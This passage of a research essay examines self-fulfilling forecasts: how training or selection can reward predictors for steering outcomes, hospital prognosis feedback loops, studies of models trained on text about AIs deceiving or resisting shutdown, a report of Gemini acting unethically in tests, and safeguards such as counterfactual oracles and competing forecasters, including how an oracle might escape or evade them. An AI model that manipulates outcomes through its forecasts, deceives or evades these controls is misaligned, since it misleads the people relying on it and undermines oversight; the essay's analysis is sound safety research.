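| Selection among models deployed in separate places | Different outcomes, each affected by its own model | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with several forecasts of one event | The same outcome | Barely, if only that event's score counts |
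| Reinforcement learning where each forecast affects its own event, or gets credit for later scores | Different outcomes | Yes |

Training on an archive of past outcomes is the safest case, since nothing a model outputs today can change who won an election last year. Online learning lets forecasts affect the training data, because the model keeps updating on new outcomes. But ordinary gradient descent treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. If a predictor started by announcing 0% for a long series of similar concerts, retraining would move its forecast to 20%, 28%, 31% and eventually an accurate 33%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind converge to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. An accurate forecast can still be harmful, as in the bank example.

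Selection is more dangerous, as in the example of the bank forecasters in separate countries. If a company tests two versions of a predictor on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lower loss, it could unintentionally reward a predictor for influencing outcomes, even if it trained each version by ordinary gradient descent.

### When a hidden incentive comes out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm still wouldn't learn that behaviour. They worried that a seemingly harmless change to the algorithm could reveal a hidden incentive.

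In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. If that other number normally has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 on the next round. The drug company example involves the same kind of trade.

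Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never sacrificed present accuracy to make later rounds easier. The next experiments added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner had its own random numbers to affect, so the selection compared learners on different outcomes. With large populations, the learners often did sacrifice present accuracy, even though the loss function had not changed.

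Another test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. The researchers set the learner to ignore all future rewards, so it should always have defected. Simple policy-gradient learners did, but population-based training again produced a lot of cooperation.

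A myopic learner could also fail this test without any selection among learners. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs that the paper shows. The learner couldn't see its previous move, and it usually repeated the same move for long stretches. Cooperation therefore mostly followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection mostly followed defection and earned −0.5. As a result, the method could estimate a higher reward for cooperating, even though defecting was better in the current round. So setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, at least when the learner can't tell what its own past actions have done.

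Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles people will click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused less change below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

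The researchers built these toy environments so that influence would be rewarded, and the simulated news readers changed under ordinary training as well. The experiments show that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a predictor will exploit its influence, but they don't measure how often real systems face such incentives.

### How language models learn to forecast

Most language models trained to forecast learn from questions that have already been resolved. *OpenForecaster* explains that waiting for future events would delay a useful training signal by at least weeks. Developers choose events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it can't have memorised the answers, and show it only information from before those events. They reward each forecast with a proper scoring rule.

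Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model and questions from a prediction market. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes similar training on about 10,000 questions, with the Brier score as the reward. The training raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five scoring rules as rewards for the same model. In the newest systems, the model also learns to search for evidence, as in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) by Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, who used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

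None of this training rewards a model for influencing events, because the events were over before training began. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes its training outcomes as "independent of the model". That is true of its archive, but the paper adds that feedback loops after deployment are "under active exploration". If people act on the forecasts, the outcomes in such a loop would no longer be independent of the model.

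*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the trade between present and future scores. Its model forecasts the same event on several dates before the event resolves, and one version keeps notes between dates. The stated objective is the sum of the scores over all the dates, but each update uses only the reward for that date, so a forecast gets no credit for making later ones easier. The researchers leave such credit to future work. It has a sensible purpose, since a good early note can improve later forecasts, and even with it their model couldn't have affected the events it forecast, which had already happened. But if developers added that credit and trained a model on live events with published forecasts, they would reward the kind of lie that emptied the drug company's project list.

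At least one system already trains a model on the outcomes of real events it has forecast. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a model up to 500 questions at 8 p.m., such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, it collects the available answers, rewards each forecast with its negative Brier loss, and updates the model's weights. It discards the questions that have no answer by then, which were about 36% of the total. After eight days, three small models had become more accurate and better calibrated.

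FutureWorld trains a predictor on the outcomes of its forecasts, but the predictor still has little to gain from influencing those outcomes. Training doesn't involve publishing the forecasts, so there is no audience to react to them. The reward for each forecast depends only on its own question. The model also makes four attempts at every question, and training rewards each attempt relative to the others on the same outcome, like the two forecasts of a single concert. However, Han and colleagues chose this design to train a good forecaster, not to prevent manipulation, and a developer could change any part of it for ordinary commercial reasons. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), recommends that training reports specify which actions receive credit, which would also help outsiders spot an incentive to mispredict.

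### Would a predictor seek influence without a reward for it?

One objection is that training gives a system no reason to influence outcomes if doing so never improved its score. This is a good objection for predictors trained on archives. It fits the results for ordinary gradient descent, which mostly produced systems that did not exploit their influence even when doing so would have improved their scores. It also applies to much of the worry about false forecasts, because the calculations above assume a predictor that searches for the lowest loss by any means, which training on an archive never requires.

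The usual reply is that myopic behaviour in training doesn't determine how a system will behave elsewhere. One predictor might report the chance it considers accurate, while another reports whatever it expects to minimize its loss. On an archive they give the same answers, because the forecast can't affect the outcome and the scoring rule is proper. With an audience of concert fans, the first announces 33% and the second announces 0%. A larger archive can't distinguish them, just as more data couldn't distinguish an honest hypothesis from a malign one that had made the same predictions so far. The inductive bias of training determines which predictor it produces.

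This makes the second predictor possible but doesn't make it likely. To find the false forecast, it has to work out how its audience will react and how that will affect its score, and none of this would have improved its forecasts in training. Byrnes's argument that planning would be a useless extra part applies here too. However, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about how people react to forecasts, so it already has much of the necessary knowledge. Krueger and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question, because their learners failed in environments that rewarded influence during training. A direct test would be to train a model only on resolved questions, then let its forecasts affect the outcomes and see whether the forecasts move away from the accurate answer.

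The objection is weaker for many of the forecasters that people use. According to Mantic, which develops forecasting systems and wrote the guest post for Thinking Machines, the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments up to March 2026 combined a general-purpose language model with a system for gathering relevant information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those language models specifically to forecast, so their behaviour as forecasters depends entirely on how their other training generalises. Much of that training rewards a model for getting things done, for example by changing a program until it passes its tests. Such a model has often been rewarded for changing things to get a better score, even if it was never rewarded for influencing events through a forecast.

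## What have real forecasts and language models shown?

The best measured evidence on self-fulfilling forecasts comes from hospitals, because doctors have long worked with them. These forecasts usually come from simple statistical models or from the doctors themselves. They show how a forecast can change what happens and still look accurate, but we can't learn from them whether an AI would choose a forecast for that reason.

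Researchers also use "self-fulfilling" for a different effect, in which a language model behaves badly because its training text describes AIs behaving badly. The prophecy comes from the people who wrote the text, and the model can fulfil it without influencing anyone.

### An accurate model that harms patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months, and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. These are the patients radiotherapy was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better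 to it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones.

| Hospital's policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only patients with a good forecast | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

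The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Under the new policy, ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, yet the AUC goes up and the Brier loss improves from 0.24 to 0.22.

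Checking the model's calibration, meaning whether its stated probabilities match the real rates, would catch the problem. The model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, and only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after doctors start using it, then either it didn't change anyone's treatment or the change had no effect. But a hospital that noticed the mismatch might retrain the model on its new data. The model would then predict 20%, its Brier loss would fall to 0.20, and the recent records would contain no sign that these patients could have done better.

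Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations and found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC without extreme treatment effects. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, and their proofs assume a model with one yes-or-no feature and doctors who previously treated either everyone or no one.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Doctors respond to a high-risk prediction with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. If it gave 100 patients an 80% risk and only 20 had the fall after treatment, an auditor who ignored the treatment would conclude that the model had overestimated the risk by a factor of four.

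So a hospital that compared models by their accuracy in use could keep the harmful radiotherapy model and discard the useful blood pressure one. Neither model has goals, but the hospital would be selecting for influence by accident, like the company that keeps whichever bank forecaster has the lowest loss.

### Forecasts about patients in a coma

Many patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If tests suggest severe brain damage, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old man in this situation. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. Hans is recorded as one more patient with bad test results who didn't recover, and doctors may use those records for the next prognosis.

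Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered. They started with 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another arrest in cases where doctors might have limited their care. Three or four experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that, with continued treatment, the patient would have woken up and left hospital.

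The typical estimate was below 1%. But at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of the cases, and all of them did in 16%. At least one put it at 10% or more in 14% of the cases, and all of them did in about 1%. So the experts thought most of these patients had almost no chance, though a minority might have had a meaningful chance.

These are opinions about something nobody observed. The experts knew that the patients had died, which could have made them more pessimistic. They also learned prognosis in a field where doctors often withdraw life support, so they may share the errors that the study was looking for. The timing is worrying regardless of the experts' opinions, because half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up.

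A better test is to follow patients whose doctors keep treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 such patients from eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma after three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at worst a moderate disability.

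In the first week, single tests wrongly predicted a poor outcome for some patients who later did well. Missing pupil and corneal reflexes did so in 5 of the 29 such patients tested, and brain-wave recordings in 2 of 19. One patient had two bad results in the first week, but both had cleared by the second week and the patient had a good outcome. If a hospital had acted on the first results, that patient might have had a poor outcome, and the prediction would have seemed correct.

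By day 14, the tests were much more reliable. None of the 16 patients with at least two bad results had a good outcome. With only 16 patients, though, this would happen about one time in 20 even if 17% of such patients could recover. Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support, that also found no false alarms for the recommended pairs of tests. They also compared their patients with 39 others whose doctors had withdrawn life support early, and whose test results were as bad as or worse than those of the patients with poor outcomes.

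This is fairly reassuring about careful prognosis. A forecast of death can be self-fulfilling and still be correct, if the patient would have died anyway. The German study could start to separate self-fulfillment from accuracy only because it included patients who kept receiving treatment despite bad forecasts.

### Crime records, elections and markets

Sometimes a forecast changes only the measurement of what it predicts. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and the police normally record 30 in each. A faulty program picks one district at random as a crime hotspot. The police send extra patrols there and record 60 crimes, so the random forecast looks accurate. If the program then trains on these records, it will keep sending patrols to the same district. Comparing the forecast with the records doesn't reveal the fault, because the extra patrols caused the difference in recorded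 crime.

Elections are harder to study. A forecast of an easy win could make the favourite's supporters stay at home, or make undecided voters join the winning side. These effects push the result in opposite directions, so it might barely change even if the forecast changed many people's behaviour. To measure them, researchers need comparable voters who haven't seen the forecast, but a national forecast reaches most of the country at once. A wrong forecast doesn't prove that people reacted to it, since the pollsters may have had a bad sample.

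In markets, influence depends heavily on reputation. When Warren Buffett's company buys a share, other investors may take this as a sign that the share is good value and buy it too. Their buying raises the price, which makes the original purchase look wise. The effect is temporary, because if the business earns less than investors hoped, the price eventually drops. A predictor therefore gains much more from its followers when it forecasts next week's price than when it forecasts profits ten years ahead.

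An influential investor can also make their own forecast wrong. Suppose private investment firms have three projects, which would return 12%, 8% and 4%, or 8% on average. The investor announces that such firms will do badly, and other investors withdraw money. The firms can then afford only the best two projects, so their average return rises to 10%. The investor looks wrong, although they were right that the third project was poor.

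These market examples are arguments, and the size of either effect would be hard to measure from prices alone. If a share goes up after a famous investor buys it, the investor may have influenced the market or may have picked a good share.

### How good are AI forecasters?

A predictor doesn't need to be very good to influence people. Doctors have used the Manchester score, a simple prognostic score for small-cell lung cancer published in 1987, to avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients who seem unlikely to benefit. Once a hospital writes a score into its procedures, the score can affect treatment even if doctors aren't persuaded by each forecast.

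AI forecasters in 2026 were useful but far from perfect on open-ended questions about the world. The model that Mantic trained earned less than half the score of a perfect forecaster. Its forecasts were accurate enough for some people to take seriously, but hardly accurate enough for a whole country to act on without question.

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) asked a language model to search the web and rate about 1,000 large American companies every trading day, starting in April 2025. The ratings came before each day's trading, so the model couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Over nine months, a portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the market index. The lowest-rated shares did about as well as the market, so the model didn't identify losers.

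The record covers only nine months, and the market was rising for most of that time. Chen and Pu made about 155,000 predictions, but these covered only around 190 trading days, and shares tend to move together. After adjusting for common sources of risk, they calculate an extra return of 0.184% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46. In a single test planned in advance, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 1.4% of the time. But there are many ways to build a portfolio from the ratings, and the advantage shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more shares. They describe the paper as a preliminary draft. It provides some evidence that the model could pick winners, but none that its picks moved prices.

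### Training a model on text about AI

A controlled experiment provides evidence for the second kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative descriptions of non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9% of the documents, which they replaced with other text from the same collection.

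Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus documents written by other AI systems. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. One set showed AIs in high-stakes situations doing what their developers would want, and the other showed them deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seeking power. The documents resembled such things as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

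The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one of them, the AI has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. These are the shares of misaligned answers before any further training:

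| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The carryover matters because the model had read thousands of documents about each article scenario, so a low score on the article questions alone might have meant only that it had learned the answers.

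The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is much weaker. A model guessing between the two options would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. Training on millions of stories about misaligned AIs raised the model's rate from slightly below 50% to about 50%, and had no effect on the textbook questions. The filtered model is better evidence, since it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But the filter also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI, so this result can't show that removing the negative discussion caused the difference.

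### Does the effect last?

Tice and colleagues also gave the models a modest version of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, using about 2 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs still gave misaligned answers to fewer of the article questions (9%) than the model trained on ordinary text (34%).

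Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AIs ended up better aligned than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But some models that read the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining stayed worse afterwards. When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model gave 15.2% misaligned answers after the further training, close to the 13.2% for a model that had read them throughout. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

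The leading models of 2026 are far larger and go through extensive reinforcement learning, which the experiment didn't include, so it is hard to know how much of this applies to them. Choosing between two written options is also very different from working on a real task for hours. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They have released the models and data, which will help other groups check the result.

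Before the further training, one of these models that is told it is an AI assistant predicts what such an assistant would do, based on the assistants described in its training text. If software then carries out the predicted actions, the model is imitating a character from that text. Some of the text comes from researchers who write about treacherous AIs, so their warnings could in principle make a model slightly more likely to imitate one.

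### A model that predicts itself

In 2026 some alignment researchers argued that language models remain predictors even when they act as assistants. On this view, a model's main prediction is about itself. Suppose a coding agent predicts that it will run a set of tests, and its software turns that prediction into a command. The prediction comes true because the agent made it. They therefore treat an action as a belief that is more likely to be true because the system holds it, and a goal as an outcome, such as the tests passing, that the system expects and that depends on its actions. The sun rising could not be a goal, because it doesn't depend on what the system does.

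This might explain a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a test scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. Its behaviour depended partly on how it classified the scenario. It avoided the bad action if it classified the scenario as a trap, but it might treat the same action as the expected move in a puzzle. A system with one fixed goal would have less reason to change its behaviour in this way, whereas a predictor would choose the action that best fits the story.

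On this account, self-fulfilling prophecies can also occur in a model's predictions about its own behavior. If a model predicts that it will be honest and acts on that prediction, the prediction comes true, and the same holds for deception. Both outcomes are fixed points, and the training text could help determine which one the model reaches. The experiment with aligned AIs fits this idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models copy the examples in their training text.

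There are reasons to be cautious about calling all of this prediction. Reinforcement learning favours actions that earn reward, whether or not they are accurate as forecasts. The definition of a goal also leaves out ambitious goals. A mathematician can spend years on a theorem without expecting to prove it, and an AI system could presumably do the same. Defenders of the account admit this gap and have not yet produced a complete mathematical version.

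### The case nobody has observed

None of these studies found an AI predictor choosing a forecast because of its effect on people. The radiotherapy model fits past data, the stock-picking model rates companies, and the models that read about AI choose between two written actions. No clear case seems to have been recorded outside a toy environment.

The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few organisations collect the data that would reveal one. They would need to show a forecast to some randomly chosen groups and keep it from others, then compare what happened. They could also ask the same predictor for a sealed forecast and a public one. An honest forecaster's answers could also differ, because the public forecast should allow for people's reactions to it. It would be more suspicious if the public forecasts kept missing the real rate in whichever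 direction made the event easier to predict, as with the forecaster who calls every concert sell-out impossible. Even this check would miss a predictor that chose, from several accurate forecasts, the one that made the event easiest to predict.

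## Can a predictor be built with no incentive to influence the world?

A predictor has no incentive to influence the world if doing so cannot improve its score. Researchers have tried to arrange this by scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads, by making predictors compete, and by training a predictor on a fixed record of the past. In theory, these designs can remove the reward for influence, but it is much harder to show that a system trained this way won't have goals anyway.

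### Why consensus doesn't help

A consensus threshold blocks a malign hypothesis when an honest one disagrees with it. But it may not block a self-fulfilling forecast, because people's reactions make the forecast accurate, so honest hypotheses can agree on it.

Suppose a predictor has three hypotheses about a bank, which give a 1%, 5% and 15% risk of failure if customers stay calm. All three imply that customers would panic at an announced risk of 60% or more, and that the bank would then fail with a probability of 99%. A rule that lets the predictor answer only when the three estimates are within five percentage points of each other would block the low forecasts and allow 99%. The rule makes things worse, because the estimates are close enough only when the forecast itself causes a panic.

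The problem remains even if the predictor's only hypothesis is exactly right. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the actual chance. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number by choosing among them.

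### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Theirs works like this, if we hide 1 answer in 100:

1. The oracle gives its forecast, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
2. In 99 cases out of 100, the operators end the oracle's run with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.
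3. In the remaining case, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

They call the third case an erasure. The reward is

I × S(outcome, forecast),

where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The forecast can't affect the outcome in the only cases that count, so the ordinary argument for honesty works again.

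In the earlier bank example, suppose the risk of failure is 5% if nobody reads a forecast. The expected Brier losses are then:

| Forecast | Loss if customers read it | Loss if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| About 42% | 0.243 | 0.182 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.931 |

An ordinary predictor scores best by announcing 99%, while the counterfactual oracle scores best by announcing 5%. Making erasures rarer shrinks all the expected losses in the last column by the same factor, so the best forecast stays the same.

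Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that the oracle is extremely capable and that some answer would persuade people to release it. Even then, the oracle gets no reward for escaping, because it is never rewarded for an answer that people read. This protection depends on the oracle caring only about that reward. A daemon could use the 99 answers that people read to pursue its own goals. The automatic scoring system also has to be secure against manipulation.

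*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same idea with a diagram of two worlds, an actual one where people read the answer and a counterfactual one where they don't. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world, so the diagram has no path from the actual world to the reward.

### The costs of an unread world

The most obvious drawback is the lack of training data. If an oracle answers ten questions a day and operators hide 1 in 100 answers, it gets only about 37 scored answers a year. Operators can reduce this problem by asking many questions at once and scoring all the answers after an erasure, or by training on past events, since nobody could have read the model's forecasts before those events happened.

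A more basic problem is that the oracle predicts what would happen if no one saw its forecast, so the forecast can be wrong once people see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. With a public forecast, each company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast therefore made 7.8 when the oracle announced 6.

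The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones. With perfect learning, the average squared error on public forecasts would still be about 19. An accurate public forecast does exist. For the company that would have made 6, it is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle has no reason to find it. (The experiment shows this gap clearly, but it doesn't test whether the design would restrain a capable manipulator, since the network was far too simple to be one.)

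Sometimes people want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose the side road from the earlier example has a 90% chance of a jam if nobody hears a forecast. If the oracle announces 90%, drivers avoid the road and the real chance drops to 18%. The forecast is then inaccurate but useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want self-defeating forecasts.

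Some questions also require someone to carry out a test. If doctors ask whether a treatment will succeed, they learn something useful only if somebody would test the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise there is no result to score.

Other predictors can undo this design. When an erasure hides an oracle's answer, the operators will be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first oracle may anticipate it and forecast a world in which people read the second answer. Suppose the operators keep asking identical oracles until one answer isn't hidden, and every oracle predicts a 99% risk that our bank will fail. Customers read the unhidden forecast and the bank fails, so the hidden forecasts score well. The oracles are again rewarded for a self-fulfilling forecast, although none is scored on an answer that people read.

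*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so the operators don't have to throw away real answers. But without real erasures, they lose a check on whether the system understands the world in which no one reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This could stop a long persuasive message, but not a self-fulfilling forecast. Seven bits can encode any whole percentage, including the 99% forecast that ruins the bank. The limit can also fail when answers are combined. If designers consider 5 bits safe and ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the oracles can together produce any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be unsafe.

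### Making predictors compete

A government choosing a policy needs forecasts it can read. It can ask what would happen under each policy, but in the earlier Covid-19 example, a forecaster scored better by exaggerating the risk of a surge under social distancing from 40% to 99%. This led the government to do nothing, which had a more predictable outcome.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, solves this by using at least two forecasters and giving each one

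its own score − the average score of the others.

The scores come from a proper scoring rule, applied only to the policy that the government chooses. A more predictable outcome helps every accurate forecaster equally, so nobody gets ahead by causing one. In the simplest version, the government is "optimistic", which means that for each policy it believes the most favourable forecast. If both forecasters are honest about doing nothing, the results are:

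| A's forecast under distancing | B's forecast under distancing | Government's choice | A's loss | B's loss | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Distancing | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 99% | 40% | Distancing | 0.588 | 0.24 | −0.348 |
| 99% | 99% | Nothing | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |

If both forecasters claim 99%, they tie. But if either switched to the honest answer of 40%, the government would choose distancing and that forecaster would be 0.348 ahead. The shared false answer is therefore not an equilibrium, because a forecaster can gain by changing only its own answer.

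Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the government chooses the policy it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that policy. With exactly two forecasters, the government can also use the average of their forecasts if its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum competition, where one side's gain is the other's loss, can achieve this result.

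The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It also allows some false forecasts about the policies that the government rejects, since nobody scores those. Hudson's stricter rule makes honesty optimal for every policy by having the government always pick a policy that the forecasters disagree about. This is risky because an honest mistake about a terrible policy could get it adopted.

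If the competing predictors are two copies of one network, they always give the same answer, so they tie whether or not it is true. Competition can make them honest only if training adjusts each copy as if the other's answer were fixed.

Hudson also ran experiments in a toy environment. Models trained by zero-sum competition didn't learn to manipulate the decision, even where the environment rewarded manipulation. Competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the reward did.

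This approach avoids the problem of several fixed points if the forecast affects the world only through the government's choice. Once the forecasters treat that choice as given, announcing a number no longer changes the probability. The approach is less useful for a bank run, where thousands of depositors react and no single decision-maker chooses the reaction. It also doesn't stop a daemon that is willing to accept a bad score. If the government believes the most favourable forecast, a daemon can get a dangerous policy adopted with a single wildly optimistic one.

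### LawZero's Scientist AI

The most ambitious attempt comes from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he was responding to signs of deception and self-preservation in existing models. He and twelve colleagues had proposed a "Scientist AI" earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system's core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, without trying to make any of them true.

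Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain the idea in non-technical terms. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to build a system with a lot of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people write, including their lies and their plans. Before training, LawZero would convert each document into a record of who said what. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would become the true statement that a certain society made this claim in a certain year. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations would go in as plain facts. If someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth pages, the predictor would learn more about the people who write them, but wouldn't necessarily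 assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

The predictor then has to explain these records. Suppose one record is that a chemist called a compound toxic. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for this, which must include "the compound is toxic". The predictor estimates the probability of that statement, and training adjusts the estimate to fit the rest of the data, such as laboratory measurements and papers by other chemists. Users can then ask whether the compound is toxic, rather than what a chemist would say about it.

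Ideally, the predictor learns the Bayesian posterior given all the records. Training minimises a loss that is zero only when the predictor matches this posterior exactly. The predictor starts from random weights, not from a language model that has learned to imitate people.

Finally, ordinary code filters the predictor's answers. It uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the risk of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call this check a guardrail.

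### What it means to be disinterested

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor disinterested if it "is given no stake" in what its predictions bring about. In an earlier version of the introduction, published on LawZero's website, they wrote that it "has no stake". The newer wording is more careful because it describes only what training does to the predictor, without guaranteeing what the predictor will be like.

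In practice, training must not reward or select a predictor based on the real, expected or desired effects of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on those effects, as well as the common practice of saving several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best with users. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Developers can also add real outcomes to the data for a later training run, as long as they treat those outcomes like any other records.

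The formal definition uses symmetry. Take any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and doesn't alter the prior probability of anything. Training is "consequence-invariant" if, for every such swap σ,

ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q),

where ν(Q′ | Q) is the probability that one training step turns predictor Q into predictor Q′. In other words, training works the same way if we relabel the futures. A process that rewarded a predictor for raising the share price of one company would fail this test, because swapping that company with an equally likely rival would change which predictors it favoured.

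In the example of the number that goes up or down, if the predictor itself is consequence-invariant, its forecasts must be symmetric around zero. If it announces a 70% chance of going up from −3, it must announce a 70% chance of going down from 3. It therefore can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because that would require pushing it up from both −3 and 3. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they haven't worked out how much protection the symmetry gives in more realistic cases.

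This symmetry requirement applies to the training process, not to every predictor it produces. An imperfect predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors.

### The safety theorem

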